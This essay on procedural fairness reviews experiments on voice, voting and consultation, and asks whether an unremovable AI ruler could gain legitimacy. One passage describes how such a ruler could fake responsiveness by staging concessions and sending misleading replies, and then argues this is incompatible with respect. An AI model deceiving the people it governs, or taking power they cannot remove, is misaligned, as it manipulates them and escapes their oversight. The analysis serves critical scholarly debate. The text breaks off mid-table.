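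This reply fits the experiment by Kleine and colleagues, in which workers showed goodwill toward impartial decision-makers. In Corgnet and Hernán-González's game, the principals profited from the agents' transfers, and the agents punished principals who overruled them. Perhaps people forgive an impartial authority for rejecting their views but suspect one that stands to gain of never having considered them. But the two games differ in other ways, including timing. The agents chose their transfers after learning that they had been overruled, while Kleine's workers showed their goodwill before they knew the decision.

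Folger himself later defended the value of voice. In *Elaborating Procedural Fairness* (1996), he, Cropanzano and colleagues traced some of the findings against it to a flaw in research design. In three new studies that corrected the flaw, people preferred the procedures that gave disputants the most voice. But this preference is compatible with the frustration effect. People may want a hearing because they expect it to matter, and then become resentful when it doesn't.

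"Blatantly biased" seems too strong a condition, though. The principals had an interest in the result, but the rules openly gave them the decision and nobody rigged anything. The Dutch employees did not describe their managers as flagrantly unfair, yet they spoke up less in response to an offer of voice when they thought their manager paid little attention. In the studies by Mayer and colleagues, voice stopped helping even though the procedure was objectively fair. A more defensible version of the reply is that voice makes things worse when people suspect self-interest or bad faith, and may merely stop helping for other reasons.

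Even this version protects an AI ruler less than it might seem to. The machine may have no use for the tax revenue, but citizens can suspect that its developers do, or that the developers' preferences still shape its decisions. Citizens would have trouble settling the matter from its record because, as explained above, an honest and competent ruler would refuse almost everybody.

The reply also strengthens Cohen's objection. If people become frustrated only when bias is blatant, they will tolerate well-hidden bias and perhaps feel grateful for the hearing. Frustration could be rare because most procedures are fair enough or because most unfair ones are unfair in ways people don't notice, and we can't determine which by counting how often people become frustrated.

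### Refusing openly or pretending to listen

Suppose a ruler has already set the fuel tax and will not change it. The ruler can say so and invite comments anyway, or let people think the rate is still undecided.

An open refusal should prevent much of the frustration, because it raises no hope. The students in the 1990 goal-setting experiment knew their goal was final and still found the procedure fairer when someone asked for their opinion. The agents in Corgnet and Hernán-González's game had a real chance of getting their way and then lost it. One of them wrote that being consulted "gives me a voice in their decision," a belief that an open refusal would rule out. People may still want to speak. In two laboratory studies, Barry and Shapiro (2000, *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?*) found that reasons for speaking other than influence became more important when influence was unavailable.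 What people hoped to achieve by speaking also depended on the motives they attributed to the authority.

But candor may work less well for a ruler that seems very confident. Two laboratory experiments in *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* compared voice before a decision with voice after it, under leaders who showed either high or low confidence. Speaking after the decision led to more negative emotion and a stronger wish to withdraw only when the leader was highly confident. An AI that announced final decisions to a whole country would presumably seem confident, and its subjects could not withdraw. Because the experiments compared late voice with early voice, they don't show whether being heard late by a confident leader is worse than not being heard at all.

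Nobody seems to have tested what happens when an authority refuses openly year after year. If the benefit of the late hearing in 1990 came from an illusion of control, it should fade as repetition dispels the illusion. If it came from feeling included, it might last, much as people don't tire of being greeted politely. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by repeating the postdecision condition over many rounds with the same people. I expect some fading either way, since a ruler that asks the same question every year and never uses the answers may come to seem forgetful or insincere, however honest it was at the start.

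Pretending to listen would probably work better at first than admitting that people have no control. Lind, Kanfer and Earley, quoted by MacCoun, warned that if voice raises perceived fairness even when the authority plainly denies people control, it is all the more likely to do so when the authority hides this. The usual answer is that a manager might get away with pseudo-voice over a single decision, but over repeated decisions employees see that nothing changes and then distrust later invitations to speak, including sincere ones.

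That answer depends on human managers being clumsy. An AI ruler could write each citizen a reply suggesting that her argument had nearly succeeded. It could also stage concessions by proposing a ten-cent tax when it had always meant to charge eight, then lowering it after the hearings. Citizens' objections would seem to succeed every year, so the frustration effect would never begin. The experimenter in 1990 did much the same with the students who spoke in time.

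If perceived legitimacy were all that mattered, a skilled enough deceiver might do better than an honest ruler. A benevolent AI ruler could not deceive its subjects and still respect them. It would have to either earn acceptance through hearings that it admitted could not change its decisions, or let evidence change those decisions and prove that it had done so. It could publish every submission and any change that resulted. But citizens would need to trust whoever checked that record, and a ruler they could not remove might also appoint the checkers.

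## The same rule chosen by vote or imposed from above

Unlike a hearing, a vote gives people a share of the decision. There are signs that people behave better under rules they helped to choose. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) cites research finding that farmers break irrigation rules less often when they wrote the rules themselves, and that people evade less tax in Swiss cantons where citizens take more part in politics. But communities that adopt a strict rule probably contain more people who would have behaved well anyway. To find out whether the vote itself matters, researchers need to put similar people under the same rule and let only some of them choose it.

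Dal Bó and colleagues did this with 276 undergraduates at Brown University, in groups of four. In each round, a student was paired with another member of her group, and both chose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earned 50 points each, and two defectors earned 40 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10. Defecting therefore earned more whatever the partner did, and by the tenth round only 7 percent of students cooperated. Each group then voted on what amounted to a fine of 12 points for defecting against a cooperator. With the fine, a student facing a cooperator would earn 48 by defecting and 50 by cooperating.

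After the students voted, a computer chose at random whether to count the votes. If it counted them, the majority's choice took effect. Otherwise, the computer randomly imposed the fine or left the game unchanged. The students learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes or the computer had decided this.

In the next round, 72 percent of students cooperated in groups that had chosen the fine, and 50 percent did in groups where the computer had imposed it. Part of this gap reflects who was in the groups, since 76 percent of students in the groups that chose the fine had voted for it, compared with 52 percent in the others. But everyone had voted, so Dal Bó and colleagues could compare students who had voted the same way.

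| Share cooperating | Fine, by vote | Fine, by computer | No fine, by vote | No fine, by computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Voted against it | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |

Among the fine's supporters, choosing it by vote added 24 points, and the gap stayed at 20 points or more through all ten remaining rounds. Among its opponents, the vote made no difference at first.

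Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted the fine in than in groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attributed 4 of these points to the different mix of voters, 36 to the fine and 14 to having chosen it. (Their published cooperation rates give 35 and 15.) So for the same mix of voters, an imposed fine produced about 70 percent of the increase in cooperation that a chosen one did. A ruler that made good rules without asking anyone would lose some of their benefit but keep most of it.

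### News about the others, or a discarded ballot

Influence in the ordinary sense cannot explain the supporters' 24 points, because students in both conditions got the fine they wanted. But they may have learned something about each other from the vote. Even with the fine, a student could expect to earn more by cooperating only if she was about 94 percent sure that her partner would cooperate too. When a group adopted the fine by vote, its members knew that at least half of them had supported it, which they could not learn from the computer's decision.

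Dal Bó and colleagues tested this with 148 more students. They told some students under an imposed fine that at least two members of their group had voted for it. Supporters who knew this cooperated 62.5 percent of the time, slightly above the original 58 percent and well below 82 percent. Knowing about the votes therefore seems to explain only about a fifth of the effect.

That still doesn't show that the students felt respected. Each member may expect the others to treat a group decision as a commitment, which would help the group cooperate even if nobody cared about having a vote. The experiment also didn't measure whether students thought the computer was entitled to impose the fine. The game's rules allowed them to defect and pay, so defecting wasn't disobedience.

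Another weakness of the comparison is that the students under the imposed fine had voted and then learned that the computer had discarded their votes. In Corgnet and Hernán-González's game, people who were asked and then overruled behaved worse than people who were never asked. Some of the 24 points may therefore reflect annoyance at being ignored rather than the value of having a vote.

Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, raised this worry and devised a method that does not require people under an imposed rule to vote. They took the cooperation rates of supporters and opponents in groups that chose the fine, 80 and 40 percent in the pooled data, and weighted them by each side's share of all voters:

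0.53 × 80 + 0.47 × 40 ≈ 61 percent

The rate under the imposed fine was 48 percent, so choosing the fine added 13 percentage points. But these data came from the 2010 experiment, in which the computer discarded votes, so the new method could not remove any annoyance this caused.

In their second experiment, 216 students at the University of York added up numbers for either a flat eight pounds or 25 pence per correct answer, and the groups under an imposed rule never voted. Under the piece rate, students whose groups had voted for it averaged 44.6 correct answers, after the same weighting, and those whose groups had no vote averaged 41.0. A difference of that size could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that a vote matters only when people's payoffs depend on one another, which they did not in this task. The effect may also have vanished because no one had cast a vote that could be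 disregarded. The experiment changed both things at once, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

### Where the effect shrinks or reverses

Markussen and Tyran (2023), in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, cite about two dozen studies in which people cooperated more when a rule was chosen by vote than when it was imposed, and at least sixteen with null, mixed or negative results. They conclude that the effect is not an established regularity. In one experiment they describe, the effect was much stronger in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, probably because one person's vote reveals more about a small group. They add that little is known about large electorates, the kind an AI ruler would replace.

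Culture may also influence whether voting on a rule increases cooperation. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld found in Switzerland that a mild fine for free riders worked much better when people had voted for it. When Björn Vollan and colleagues repeated the experiment in China, people cooperated more when the rule was imposed. This recalls Tyler's finding that respectful treatment matters less to people who are comfortable with autocratic authority. But Markussen and Tyran also report positive effects of voting in Uganda and Egypt, so the difference is not simply between the West and everywhere else.

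Gallier (2017), in *Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games*, combined Tyran and Feld's rule with the random override, using 402 participants in Mannheim. Each member of a three-person group had 20 units to keep or put into a common pot, and the rule fined anyone who gave less than the full amount. The fine was only 4 units, so members still earned the most by keeping everything. Groups that chose the rule gave 8.2 units more than groups that rejected it. The rule itself accounted for 7.1 of those units, and the 1.0 attributed to choosing it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

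Opponents of the rule gave 14.7 units when the majority had outvoted them. They gave 9.8 when the computer imposed the rule without revealing the vote, and 2.0 when it imposed the rule and revealed that most of the group had wanted it, though the last figure comes from just four people and deserves little weight. Markussen and Tyran describe voting as making the losers less cooperative, but Gallier's averages don't show that. The losers seem to have been at least as willing to cooperate after being outvoted by their peers as after a computer imposed the rule at random. Under an AI ruler, a citizen who opposed a rule would not have the consolation of having lost to people with the same power as herself.

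More recent experiments have mostly addressed different questions. In *Institutional Preferences in the Laboratory*, Zhong, Jacoby and colleagues (2025) let players change the payoffs of their own games to see whether groups can reach cooperation, which concerns the quality of the rules people pick. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026) reports that groups that voted on how to divide the returns from a public good contributed more than groups that had to split them equally. But the voters could adopt a different rule, so the result does not isolate the value of choosing. When voting cost more, more people left it to others.

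In the experiment reported in *A simple twist of fate* (Fatas, Restrepo-Plaza and Banuri, 2024), citizens contributed about as much to a public good when they could vote as when they couldn't. They still benefited from the vote, because policymakers kept less for themselves when citizens could replace them. A benevolent ruler, by definition, needs no such check, but its subjects would have to be sure that it was benevolent and would stay that way.

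### Satisfaction in Indonesian villages

Laboratory votes concern small sums among strangers. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to two ways of choosing which infrastructure projects to propose for funding. In 32 villages, representatives decided at meetings of about 48 people. In the other 17, all adults could vote, and about 800 did in the average village. Each village chose a general project and a women's project, which only women took part in choosing.

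Voting made villagers much happier with the general project chosen, though it did not change the type of project. The share of villagers who said a project matched their wishes rose by 21 percentage points, and the share who expected to benefit from it rose by 18. Villagers were also 17 points more likely to say they would contribute labor, money or food. These gains shrank only modestly when Olken adjusted for the project's type and location and for whether it was the villager's own favorite. For the women's project, satisfaction rose clearly only among women, the people who had gained a vote.

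This is probably the best evidence that a vote has value apart from its results. Each villager had little influence, so influence seems an unlikely explanation unless people greatly overestimate what one vote can do. Information may have played some part. Villagers who could vote were 18 to 25 percentage points more likely to know which projects had won, and people may think better of a project they have heard of.

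Some of the recognition may have come from other villagers. Villagers with a vote were 34 points more likely to report that somebody had tried to win their support for a project or a representative. Neighbors now had a reason to persuade a poor farmer whose opinion nobody had needed under the old system. If being courted made people feel that they counted, part of the respect that a vote brings comes from other citizens, and a courteous ruler could not easily replace it. Under an AI ruler, only the ruler would have a reason to ask the woman with the long drive what she thinks of the fuel tax.

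Olken also considers a less flattering explanation, that powerful villagers traded promises for support. One village head persuaded a hamlet to vote for another hamlet's project by promising to lobby for a road. But only two people in the survey said anyone had offered them something, and Olken found no systematic sign of such deals.

The study has limits as evidence about rulers. It compared a vote by everyone with a meeting of representatives, so no village had a decision imposed by an outsider. The survey took place before any construction, and only 23 of the 98 proposals later received funding. The most important limit may be that voting made the decision more acceptable but did not change what people thought of the village head or the president.

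### A right that people value without using it

Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Beyond Outcomes*, tested whether people value the right to vote apart from the policies it produces. Swiss cantons differ in how much direct democracy they allow, and foreign residents live under a canton's policies but cannot vote. If stronger voting rights only improved government, both citizens and foreigners should be more satisfied with their lives where those rights are stronger. Any additional gain among citizens would measure the value of having the right itself. Using more than 6,000 interviews, Frey and Stutzer found such a gain. Taking part in politics brought no similar benefit.

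Like Avery's finding about the opportunity to speak, this fits the relational model. But it also fits the control model, since people who don't use their vote can still use it when something important comes up. Frey and Stutzer mention both influence and inclusion.

The comparison also depends on citizens and foreigners getting equally good results from the political system. Olken points out that direct democracy changes policy as well as participation. Foreigners can't vote, so referendums presumably pull policy toward what citizens want, and citizens may be happier simply because they get their way more often. Frey and Stutzer acknowledge that their method assumes cantons do not differ systematically in how they treat foreigners.

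Even if the gain does come from recognition, part of it may depend on the contrast with neighbors who cannot vote, and that contrast would disappear if everyone lost the vote. (Some philosophers argue that denying people a vote denies them equal status whether or not anyone else has one, but that is a claim about what people are owed, and life satisfaction can't test it.)

The evidence that people value control is firmer when membership is not at stake. In Bartling, Fehr and Herz's *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), participants could make a decision about a risky project themselves or delegate it to someone else. Each participant stated the minimum effort she would require from the other person before delegating. At that level of effort, the two options should have been equally attractive to her. She later valued two gambles with the same odds and payoffs as those options,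 but with no decision attached. If she valued the gamble that matched delegation more highly, the difference was what she had been willing to give up to stay in charge.

A large majority of participants gave something up to keep the decision, and the premium averaged about 17 percent. Information about others can't explain this, because the gambles already included the odds that each option implied. Recognition probably doesn't explain it either, since nobody learned from a participant's keeping the decision that the participant belonged. This is evidence that *a*, the weight on control for its own sake in the first section's equation, is above zero.

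But the participants were protecting sole control over a decision that affected their own earnings, while a voter has only a tiny share of control over decisions that affect everyone. The result may therefore apply more to an AI that chose people's jobs or medical treatment than to one that set taxes. Some participants may also have disliked giving power to another person, and they might mind giving it to a machine less, or more.

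### An authority that gave no reasons

None of these studies tested an authority that imposed a rule respectfully. The computer at Brown was impartial only in that it chose at random, and it neither explained its decision nor acknowledged the students whose votes it had ignored. The experiment therefore compared people whose votes counted with people whose votes were ignored and who were shown no respect. Both theories predict that the second group will cooperate less.

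Suppose an authority had imposed the fine after explaining that it would leave everyone better off, answering objections and showing that it understood why some students opposed the fine. If cooperation among the fine's supporters had risen from 58 percent to about 82 percent, respect could apparently have the same effect as a vote. If it had stayed near 58 percent, the result would seriously weaken the relational model, at least as a defense of unelected rulers.

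A fair test would also have to impose the rule on people who had never voted, so that they can't resent having their votes discarded. Another group should get the same explanation in a curt notice, because reasons can help people coordinate even when given without courtesy. The researchers should also ask the students whether the authority had the right to impose the rule, since they might cooperate only because the explanation convinced them that others would.

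## Governments that consult citizens but keep the decision

Some authoritarian governments invite the public to comment on draft laws but keep the decision for themselves and cannot be voted out. Political scientists call this consultative authoritarianism. It is the closest existing example of a ruler that listens without giving up control, although its officials have interests of their own and can punish their critics.

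China's parliament, the National People's Congress, opens draft laws to online comment for 30 days (Fisman, Li and Miao, 2026, *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*). According to Teets (2024), each comment is short, comes from one person and is visible only to the officials who receive it. A citizen whose comment has no effect therefore can't see on the platform whether thousands of others made the same point.

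Chinese commenters cannot vote on the law or remove the government, but their comments do have some effect. An essay in La Vie des idées (2026) cites research by Yoel Kornreich in which people who cared about a particular issue used online platforms to influence administrative decisions within narrow limits. According to the essay, a regime might want this because it can gather information and defuse trouble without giving up control.

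### Who warmed to the portal

*Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits* (2017), by the political scientist Rory Truex, reports a survey experiment with Chinese internet users. Truex randomly chose some of them to see the National People's Congress's new online participation portals. Those who saw the portals expressed more satisfaction with the regime and thought the government more responsive, but these effects appeared only among less educated, politically excluded citizens. *Shoring Up Autocracy*, a study of similar channels in Putin's Russia, cites Truex's experiment as a rare exception in a field that knew little about how such channels affect public opinion.

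Perhaps people who had never had a say were pleased to be offered even a limited one, while educated people could tell how limited it was. The excluded may also have hoped for practical help. Jiang, Meng and Zhang (2019), in *From Internet to Social Safety Net*, analyzed more than 900,000 petitions on a major Chinese platform and found that a substantial share concerned lower-class issues and came from less developed rural and suburban areas. Someone who needs a welfare payment has reasons besides feeling respected to welcome a responsive government.

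Either explanation is a problem for an AI ruler that replaces an elected government. Its subjects would be used to having more say than it offered, so they would resemble the people the portals did not impress.

Using a portal can also affect people differently from seeing one. *Participation Disenchants* (Bogs, 2026) uses survey data and online fieldwork to study Chinese citizens who took part in politics online. The evidence suggests that after their first attempt they felt less able to influence the government this way, because the experience was sobering and they came to think the regime less responsive. Bogs concludes that when such regimes persuade more people to comment, they learn more, but their propaganda about listening becomes less convincing. The decline after participation resembles the frustration effect, but it is a decline in people's belief in their own influence, and it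 seems to take only one attempt.

### An invitation to comment in Vietnam

Malesky and Taussig's *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies* reports the most thorough test of consultation without control, an experiment with Vietnamese firms. The researchers worked with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which has close ties to the government, while the labor ministry was drafting a regulation to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. They randomly divided 1,200 firms into three groups, and research teams visited the firms. One group of 388 watched a video about the chamber's general efforts to gather firms' views. Another 295 received the draft regulation and watched a video about its requirements. The remaining 517 got the same information as the second group, then answered questions about the cost and quality of each main clause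 and how to improve it.

About a year later, the chamber offered the firms a free visit from a chemical safety expert, and 830 took part in the second round. In both rounds, the teams asked the firms whether officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them.

| Thought officials understood firms like theirs | First visit | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms asked to comment | 49.8% | 73.4% | +23.6 points |
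| Other firms | 52.4% | 69.2% | +16.8 points |

The invitation therefore added about 7 points to a rise that was happening anyway. The underlying rise may have come from every firm's unusually friendly contact with the chamber. Invited firms were also 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to let the expert onto the factory floor. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer, because the chamber's links to the state gave firms a reason to keep the expert out, and 38 percent did.

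Firms that learned about the regulation but were not asked for their views were no more willing to open their doors than firms that had seen only the general video. Sending 97 of these firms a report on how the ministry had revised the draft and answered comments made no difference either. An AI ruler might likewise gain little from explaining its decisions clearly if it never asked people for their views.

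Real influence can't account for much of the effect. Firms' comments contributed directly to only three changes in the regulation, and just 28 percent of the invited firms made comments specific enough to be useful. When Malesky and Taussig dropped those firms, along with similar ones from the other groups, the estimated effect of the invitation grew. Avery's students likewise cared more about having the opportunity to speak than about speaking. Firms with serious comments may also have noticed how little came of them, as Bogs's participants did, though firms that comment in detail probably differ from the rest in other ways.

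Imagined influence is harder to rule out as an explanation. Of the invited firms, 91 percent agreed that giving comments had improved their opinion of the regulation's quality, and Malesky and Taussig concede that previously disenfranchised managers may have been encouraged by seeing themselves as influential. These managers may have had the same illusion of control that made the 1990 goal-setting experiment hard to interpret.

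The effect on safety is less certain than the effect on access. Counting a refusal as complete non-compliance, firms met 40 percent of the relevant clauses if they had been invited to comment, 35 percent if they had only been informed, and 36 percent if they had seen the general video. After adjustments, the estimated gain from the invitation was 5.5 points. But firms that let the expert in met 61 percent of the clauses on average. If the invitation opened an extra 9 percent of factories, and these were no better or worse than the rest, the average would rise by

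0.09 × 61 ≈ 5.5 points,

which is the whole of the gain. The invitation may have made firms more willing to show their factories to an official expert without making any factory safer. In districts where nearly every firm opened its doors, Malesky and Taussig found a gain of about 6 points, which suggests a real improvement, but with only 207 firms it could be chance. They had also not listed access as an outcome in the plan they registered before the experiment.

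The effect was strongest among small and medium-sized firms, which large, well-connected companies usually crowd out of Vietnamese policymaking. In a 2016 survey, 61 percent of domestic private firms said the state favored large, elite ones. So in Vietnam, as in China, consultation seems to have had the most effect on people who were used to being ignored.

Visiting every firm is too expensive for most governments. An AI ruler could talk at length with each of its subjects, but Malesky and Taussig leave open whether people consulted through technology would still feel heard. Consulting some people may be enough to improve others' opinion of the government. In an online experiment with 121 managers in Ho Chi Minh City, Malesky and Taussig (2019) found that managers who learned that other firms had taken part thought better of the state's regulatory authority, though not of the regulation itself.

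The researchers also ask how long firms will believe they have a voice if the government consults them only for show. They describe the early evidence as mixed, and their own experiment covered only one regulation.

### Whether people answer freely

Malesky and Taussig feared that asking firms about the Communist Party's authority would produce insincere praise, so they asked how well officials understood business. Their measure of legitimacy is therefore closer to a rating of competence. A firm could think the inspectors were competent without thinking the Party had any right to rule.

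Surveys in China face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025), a review of these surveys, notes that respondents may fear surveillance and that some treat a survey as an exam with a correct answer. Researchers can address this with a list experiment. Some respondents see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. Others see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the leader. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to reveal their own opinion of it. In one study Truex describes, about 95 percent of respondents expressed support for Xi Jinping when asked directly, but a list experiment put his support at only 65 to 70 percent.

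*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys* discusses a list experiment by Wenfang Tang that, unlike others, found no concealment. But some of its statements were about facts that others could check, such as whether the respondent attended a weekly sports match. Interviewers in face-to-face surveys have also reported seeing people count the items on their fingers, which makes their answers less secret. Truex thinks that support for the Party is broad but that surveys almost certainly inflate it.

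If everyone exaggerates their satisfaction by the same amount, the exaggeration cancels out when the portal experiment compares one random group with another. It would not cancel out if seeing an official website reminded people which answer was expected, and the result could then partly reflect caution. This is a particular worry because Truex found the portals' effect among the less educated and others on the margins of Chinese society. Much the same people are among the most likely to avoid sensitive questions. The Vietnamese firms' willingness to admit an inspector is better evidence, because admitting one was a burden to them.

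Fear and social pressure can also distort what a government hears in a consultation. In August 2023, China's parliament proposed penalizing vaguely defined acts "harming national sentiments". In an experiment during the public comment period, Fisman and colleagues showed people short videos about the proposal and recorded whether they were willing to send the government feedback. Their paper, *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, reports that videos critical of the law raised the share willing to send opposing comments by 6.6 percentage points, or 58 percent, and nationalist videos lowered it by 4.8 points, or 42 percent. These figures imply that only about 11 percent of people who saw neither kind were willing to object. In a follow-up, the researchers told people how much others disapproved of the law's critics, and the videos then had no effect on anyone's willingness to comment.

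A benevolent AI ruler would not punish critics, but its subjects would speak freely to it only if they were sure of that, and even then they might worry about how their neighbors would react. An elected government learns what people think of it from a secret ballot. Without one, even an honest ruler, or anyone studying its subjects, would have trouble finding out whether they regarded it as legitimate.

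### Respect as a forecast

Americans can criticize Congress without much fear, so *Governing amid Diversity* gives clearer evidence of how procedure affects legitimacy. Tyler repeated the abortion-funding experiment with another 502 people, changing the topic to job training for Black Americans.

Both experiments suggest that people can recognize a fair procedure and still judge politicians mostly by the result. When people rated the procedure's fairness, a balanced committee and open hearings together accounted for 2.6 times as much of the variation as agreement with the decision in the abortion experiment, and 4 times as much in the job-training experiment. When they said whether they would vote for a member of Congress who supported the decision, agreement accounted for 5 times as much of the variation as the two procedural features in the abortion experiment, and 2.2 times as much in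 the job-training experiment.

Tyler's survey is more encouraging for a respectful ruler. Respondents' sense of obligation to obey was almost unrelated to whether Congress made decisions that favored them (a weight of .04), and more strongly related to standing (.11) and, as noted earlier, neutrality. Americans of different races, incomes, levels of education and political views also seemed to agree on what made a procedure fair, whereas Chinese respondents' reactions to the portals varied with their education.

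The weights can't cleanly separate how people are treated from what they expect to get, because the survey questions mix the two. Tyler measured standing by asking whether Congress was concerned about protecting the average citizen's rights. A person who says yes may feel recognized as a member of the nation, but she may also expect Congress to protect her rights, which is a benefit. One of the neutrality questions was whether Congress gets the information it needs, and people who think so probably expect better laws. The measure of favorable outcomes also partly captures treatment, since one of its two questions was whether members of Congress try to be fair to people in their districts.

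*The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* tested whether trust, neutrality and standing matter partly because people care about resources, meaning what they receive, as well as about belonging. In the first study, Salvadorans rated their national government and a procedure for seeking redress after a violation of their rights. They rated each on trust, neutrality, standing, the outcome, and the fairness of both the outcome and the procedure. Trust, neutrality and standing affected perceived fairness through both concerns. The second study asked people in the United States about a recent encounter with another individual, measured the main concepts differently, and again supported the resource explanation.

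The woman with the long drive may feel that she counts if a ruler listens carefully to her complaint about the fuel tax. She also learns something about what the ruler will do next year, when it decides where to build the hospitals. If it took her commute seriously this time, it will probably consider her needs then too.

Defenders of the AI ruler tend to argue that people can do without control because respect strongly predicts legitimacy and is distinct from control. That conclusion doesn't follow if, as the resource reading holds, people value respect because it predicts good outcomes. They may then want respect for the same reason they want control, and they would still care about the outcomes even when they rely on respect as a sign of them.

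The equation from the first section can show how much might depend on this. It gave respect a weight *b*. Suppose that

b = r + o × f,

where *r* is the value of recognition for its own sake, *o* is how much people care about outcomes, and *f* is how strongly they believe that a respectful authority will deliver good ones. A survey that finds *b* to be 0.6 can't say what it is made of. Recognition could supply all of it, or *r* could be 0.2, *o* 0.8 and *f* 0.5, in which case two-thirds of the value of respect is a forecast.

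That forecast may depend on control. People might believe a courteous official partly because somebody can discipline or replace one who turns out to be insincere. If nobody could remove the ruler and *f* fell from 0.5 to 0.1, *b* would fall from 0.6 to 0.28, and the same courtesy would produce less than half as much legitimacy. These numbers are invented, but all the existing estimates of *b* concern authorities that answer to someone, if only to a higher authority, so they may not apply to a ruler that answers to nobody.

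A defender could reply that a truly benevolent ruler would prove the forecast right. After twenty years of good government, people might trust its courtesy more than they trusted a politician's. That seems plausible, but it makes people's acceptance of the ruler depend on its results. The relational model was attractive because respect could lead people to accept an authority even when they disliked its decisions. The more respect works as a forecast, the less it can do this when the forecast keeps proving wrong.

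The resource reading has limits too. The Salvadoran and American studies found relational effects as well as resource effects, so recognition still has some value. In the experiments by Hildreth and colleagues, the expectation of winning did not explain why having a say made a contest seem fairer. The evidence for the resource reading also comes from people's ratings of past experiences, and those who were happy with what they got may have remembered the authority as more respectful than it was.

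### Where people would accept such a ruler

The effect of respect also depends on whom the ruler governs. Among the American employees described earlier, those high in power distance, who prefer autocratic authority, cared less about treatment than about outcomes. Tyler and colleagues found the same pattern among employees mostly from Hong Kong, with some from Germany. Those low in power distance gave treatment a weight of .66 and outcomes .23, while those high in power distance gave treatment .40 and outcomes .44.

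These weights give a rough prediction of how willing people would be to accept a decision if an authority treated them one standard deviation better than average but gave them a result one standard deviation worse than average, or the reverse. The predictions below are also in standard deviations from the average.

| | Low power distance | High power distance |
|---|---|---|
| Good treatment, bad outcome (US) | +0.49 | −0.28 |
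| Good treatment, bad outcome (Hong Kong and Germany) | +0.43 | −0.04 |
| Bad treatment, good outcome (US) | −0.49 | +0.28 |
| Bad treatment, good outcome (Hong Kong and Germany) | −0.43 | +0.04 |

Respect can thus make up for a bad outcome among people low in power distance, but not among others. But people low in power distance also want authorities to consult them, so a ruler they could neither influence nor remove might seem disrespectful to them, however politely it spoke. With the American weights and the same bad outcome, treatment would have to stay at least 0.31 standard deviations above average (.22 ÷ .71) for their acceptance to stay at or above average. The ruler could therefore lose some perceived respect, but not much, before acceptance fell below average. These employees could quit, and their supervisors had bosses, so nobody has measured how much people would mind losing control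 altogether.

People high in power distance might accept the ruler even if they didn't feel respected, either because it governed well or because they think people ought to obey authorities. China may offer an example of both. Truex describes one school of researchers who attribute support for the Communist Party to economic growth, especially people's own rising incomes. Another school attributes it to a Confucian tradition of obedience.

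Tyler and colleagues call their power-distance scales weak, so the finding needs some care. When they split the American scale into parts, a belief in loyalty and obedience seemed to account for the pattern, while a preference for autocratic management did not. So the people who are not swayed by respect may be those who believe in following orders, regardless of who gives them or how. Employees low in power distance also felt more committed to their organization and drew more of their sense of self from it, which seems to be why they cared about how it treated them.

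Village elections in China suggest that control can matter even where many people are supposed to defer to authority. In research by Manion that Truex cites, these elections raised trust in the lowest levels of government, but mainly where villagers had a meaningful choice. Authoritarian governments can also let citizens make some decisions without giving up control of the state. Wu, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale field experiment on participatory decision-making in China*, describe a program reaching more than 20 million people in which randomly chosen communities decided how to spend local budgets. An AI ruler could likewise let citizens make decisions about fuel taxes or hospitals, and its defenders would have to explain why it should keep those decisions for itself.

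Attitudes to power vary within countries as well as between them, so any large population would include people high in power distance and people low in it. Tyler and colleagues expect disputes between these two kinds of people to be the hardest, because no single procedure is likely to satisfy both. An AI ruler could try to avoid this problem by consulting the citizens who like to be consulted and simply giving instructions to the rest. This would work until a citizen who had not been consulted learned that the ruler had asked for her neighbor's opinion.

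## AI judges that grant a hearing

Every authority discussed so far was human, except the computer that discarded students' votes at Brown. Experiments about court cases come closest to testing a machine in charge, because researchers can keep the case and the ruling the same and change only the judge. Most of these experiments have found a human-AI fairness gap, meaning that people rate the same procedure as less fair when an AI decides. An AI ruler would start with this disadvantage, and its defenders would hope that a respectful hearing could make up for it.

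In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested that hope on representative samples of Americans in September 2020 and March 2021, before conversational AI was common. Each participant read one story about a 25-year-old named John Smith. In the first study, Smith wanted a refund on a $2,500 camera, bail on a marijuana charge or a light sentence for manslaughter, and he always lost. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, and was described as highly competent.

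The stories also varied in whether John got a hearing and whether anyone could follow the reasoning behind the decision. In a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words so that the algorithm could consider his arguments and assess his credibility and emotions. An "interpretable" decision followed a flowchart that John or anyone else could rerun to see how much each factor had mattered. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

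In the first study, with 1,710 people, an AI judge lowered the fairness rating by 0.466 points, while a hearing raised it by 0.297 and an interpretable decision by 0.305. The figure for a hearing is an average over human and AI judges, so it doesn't show that a hearing could recover almost two-thirds of what the AI loses. A hearing added 0.47 points for the human judge and only 0.13 for the AI, although a difference that large could still be due to chance in a study of this size.

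Chen and colleagues stress that the gap did not reliably grow with the stakes. Their estimates rise from 0.35 points for the camera refund to 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence, but the study was too small to tell whether that pattern is real. An AI ruler would make much weightier decisions than a camera refund, so its defenders have some reason to worry that it is.

### What the hearing was worth

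The second study used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. This time the AI lowered fairness by 0.578 points, a hearing raised it by 0.287 and an interpretable decision by 0.295. The coefficients that Chen and colleagues report give these average ratings:

| Who decides on bail | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
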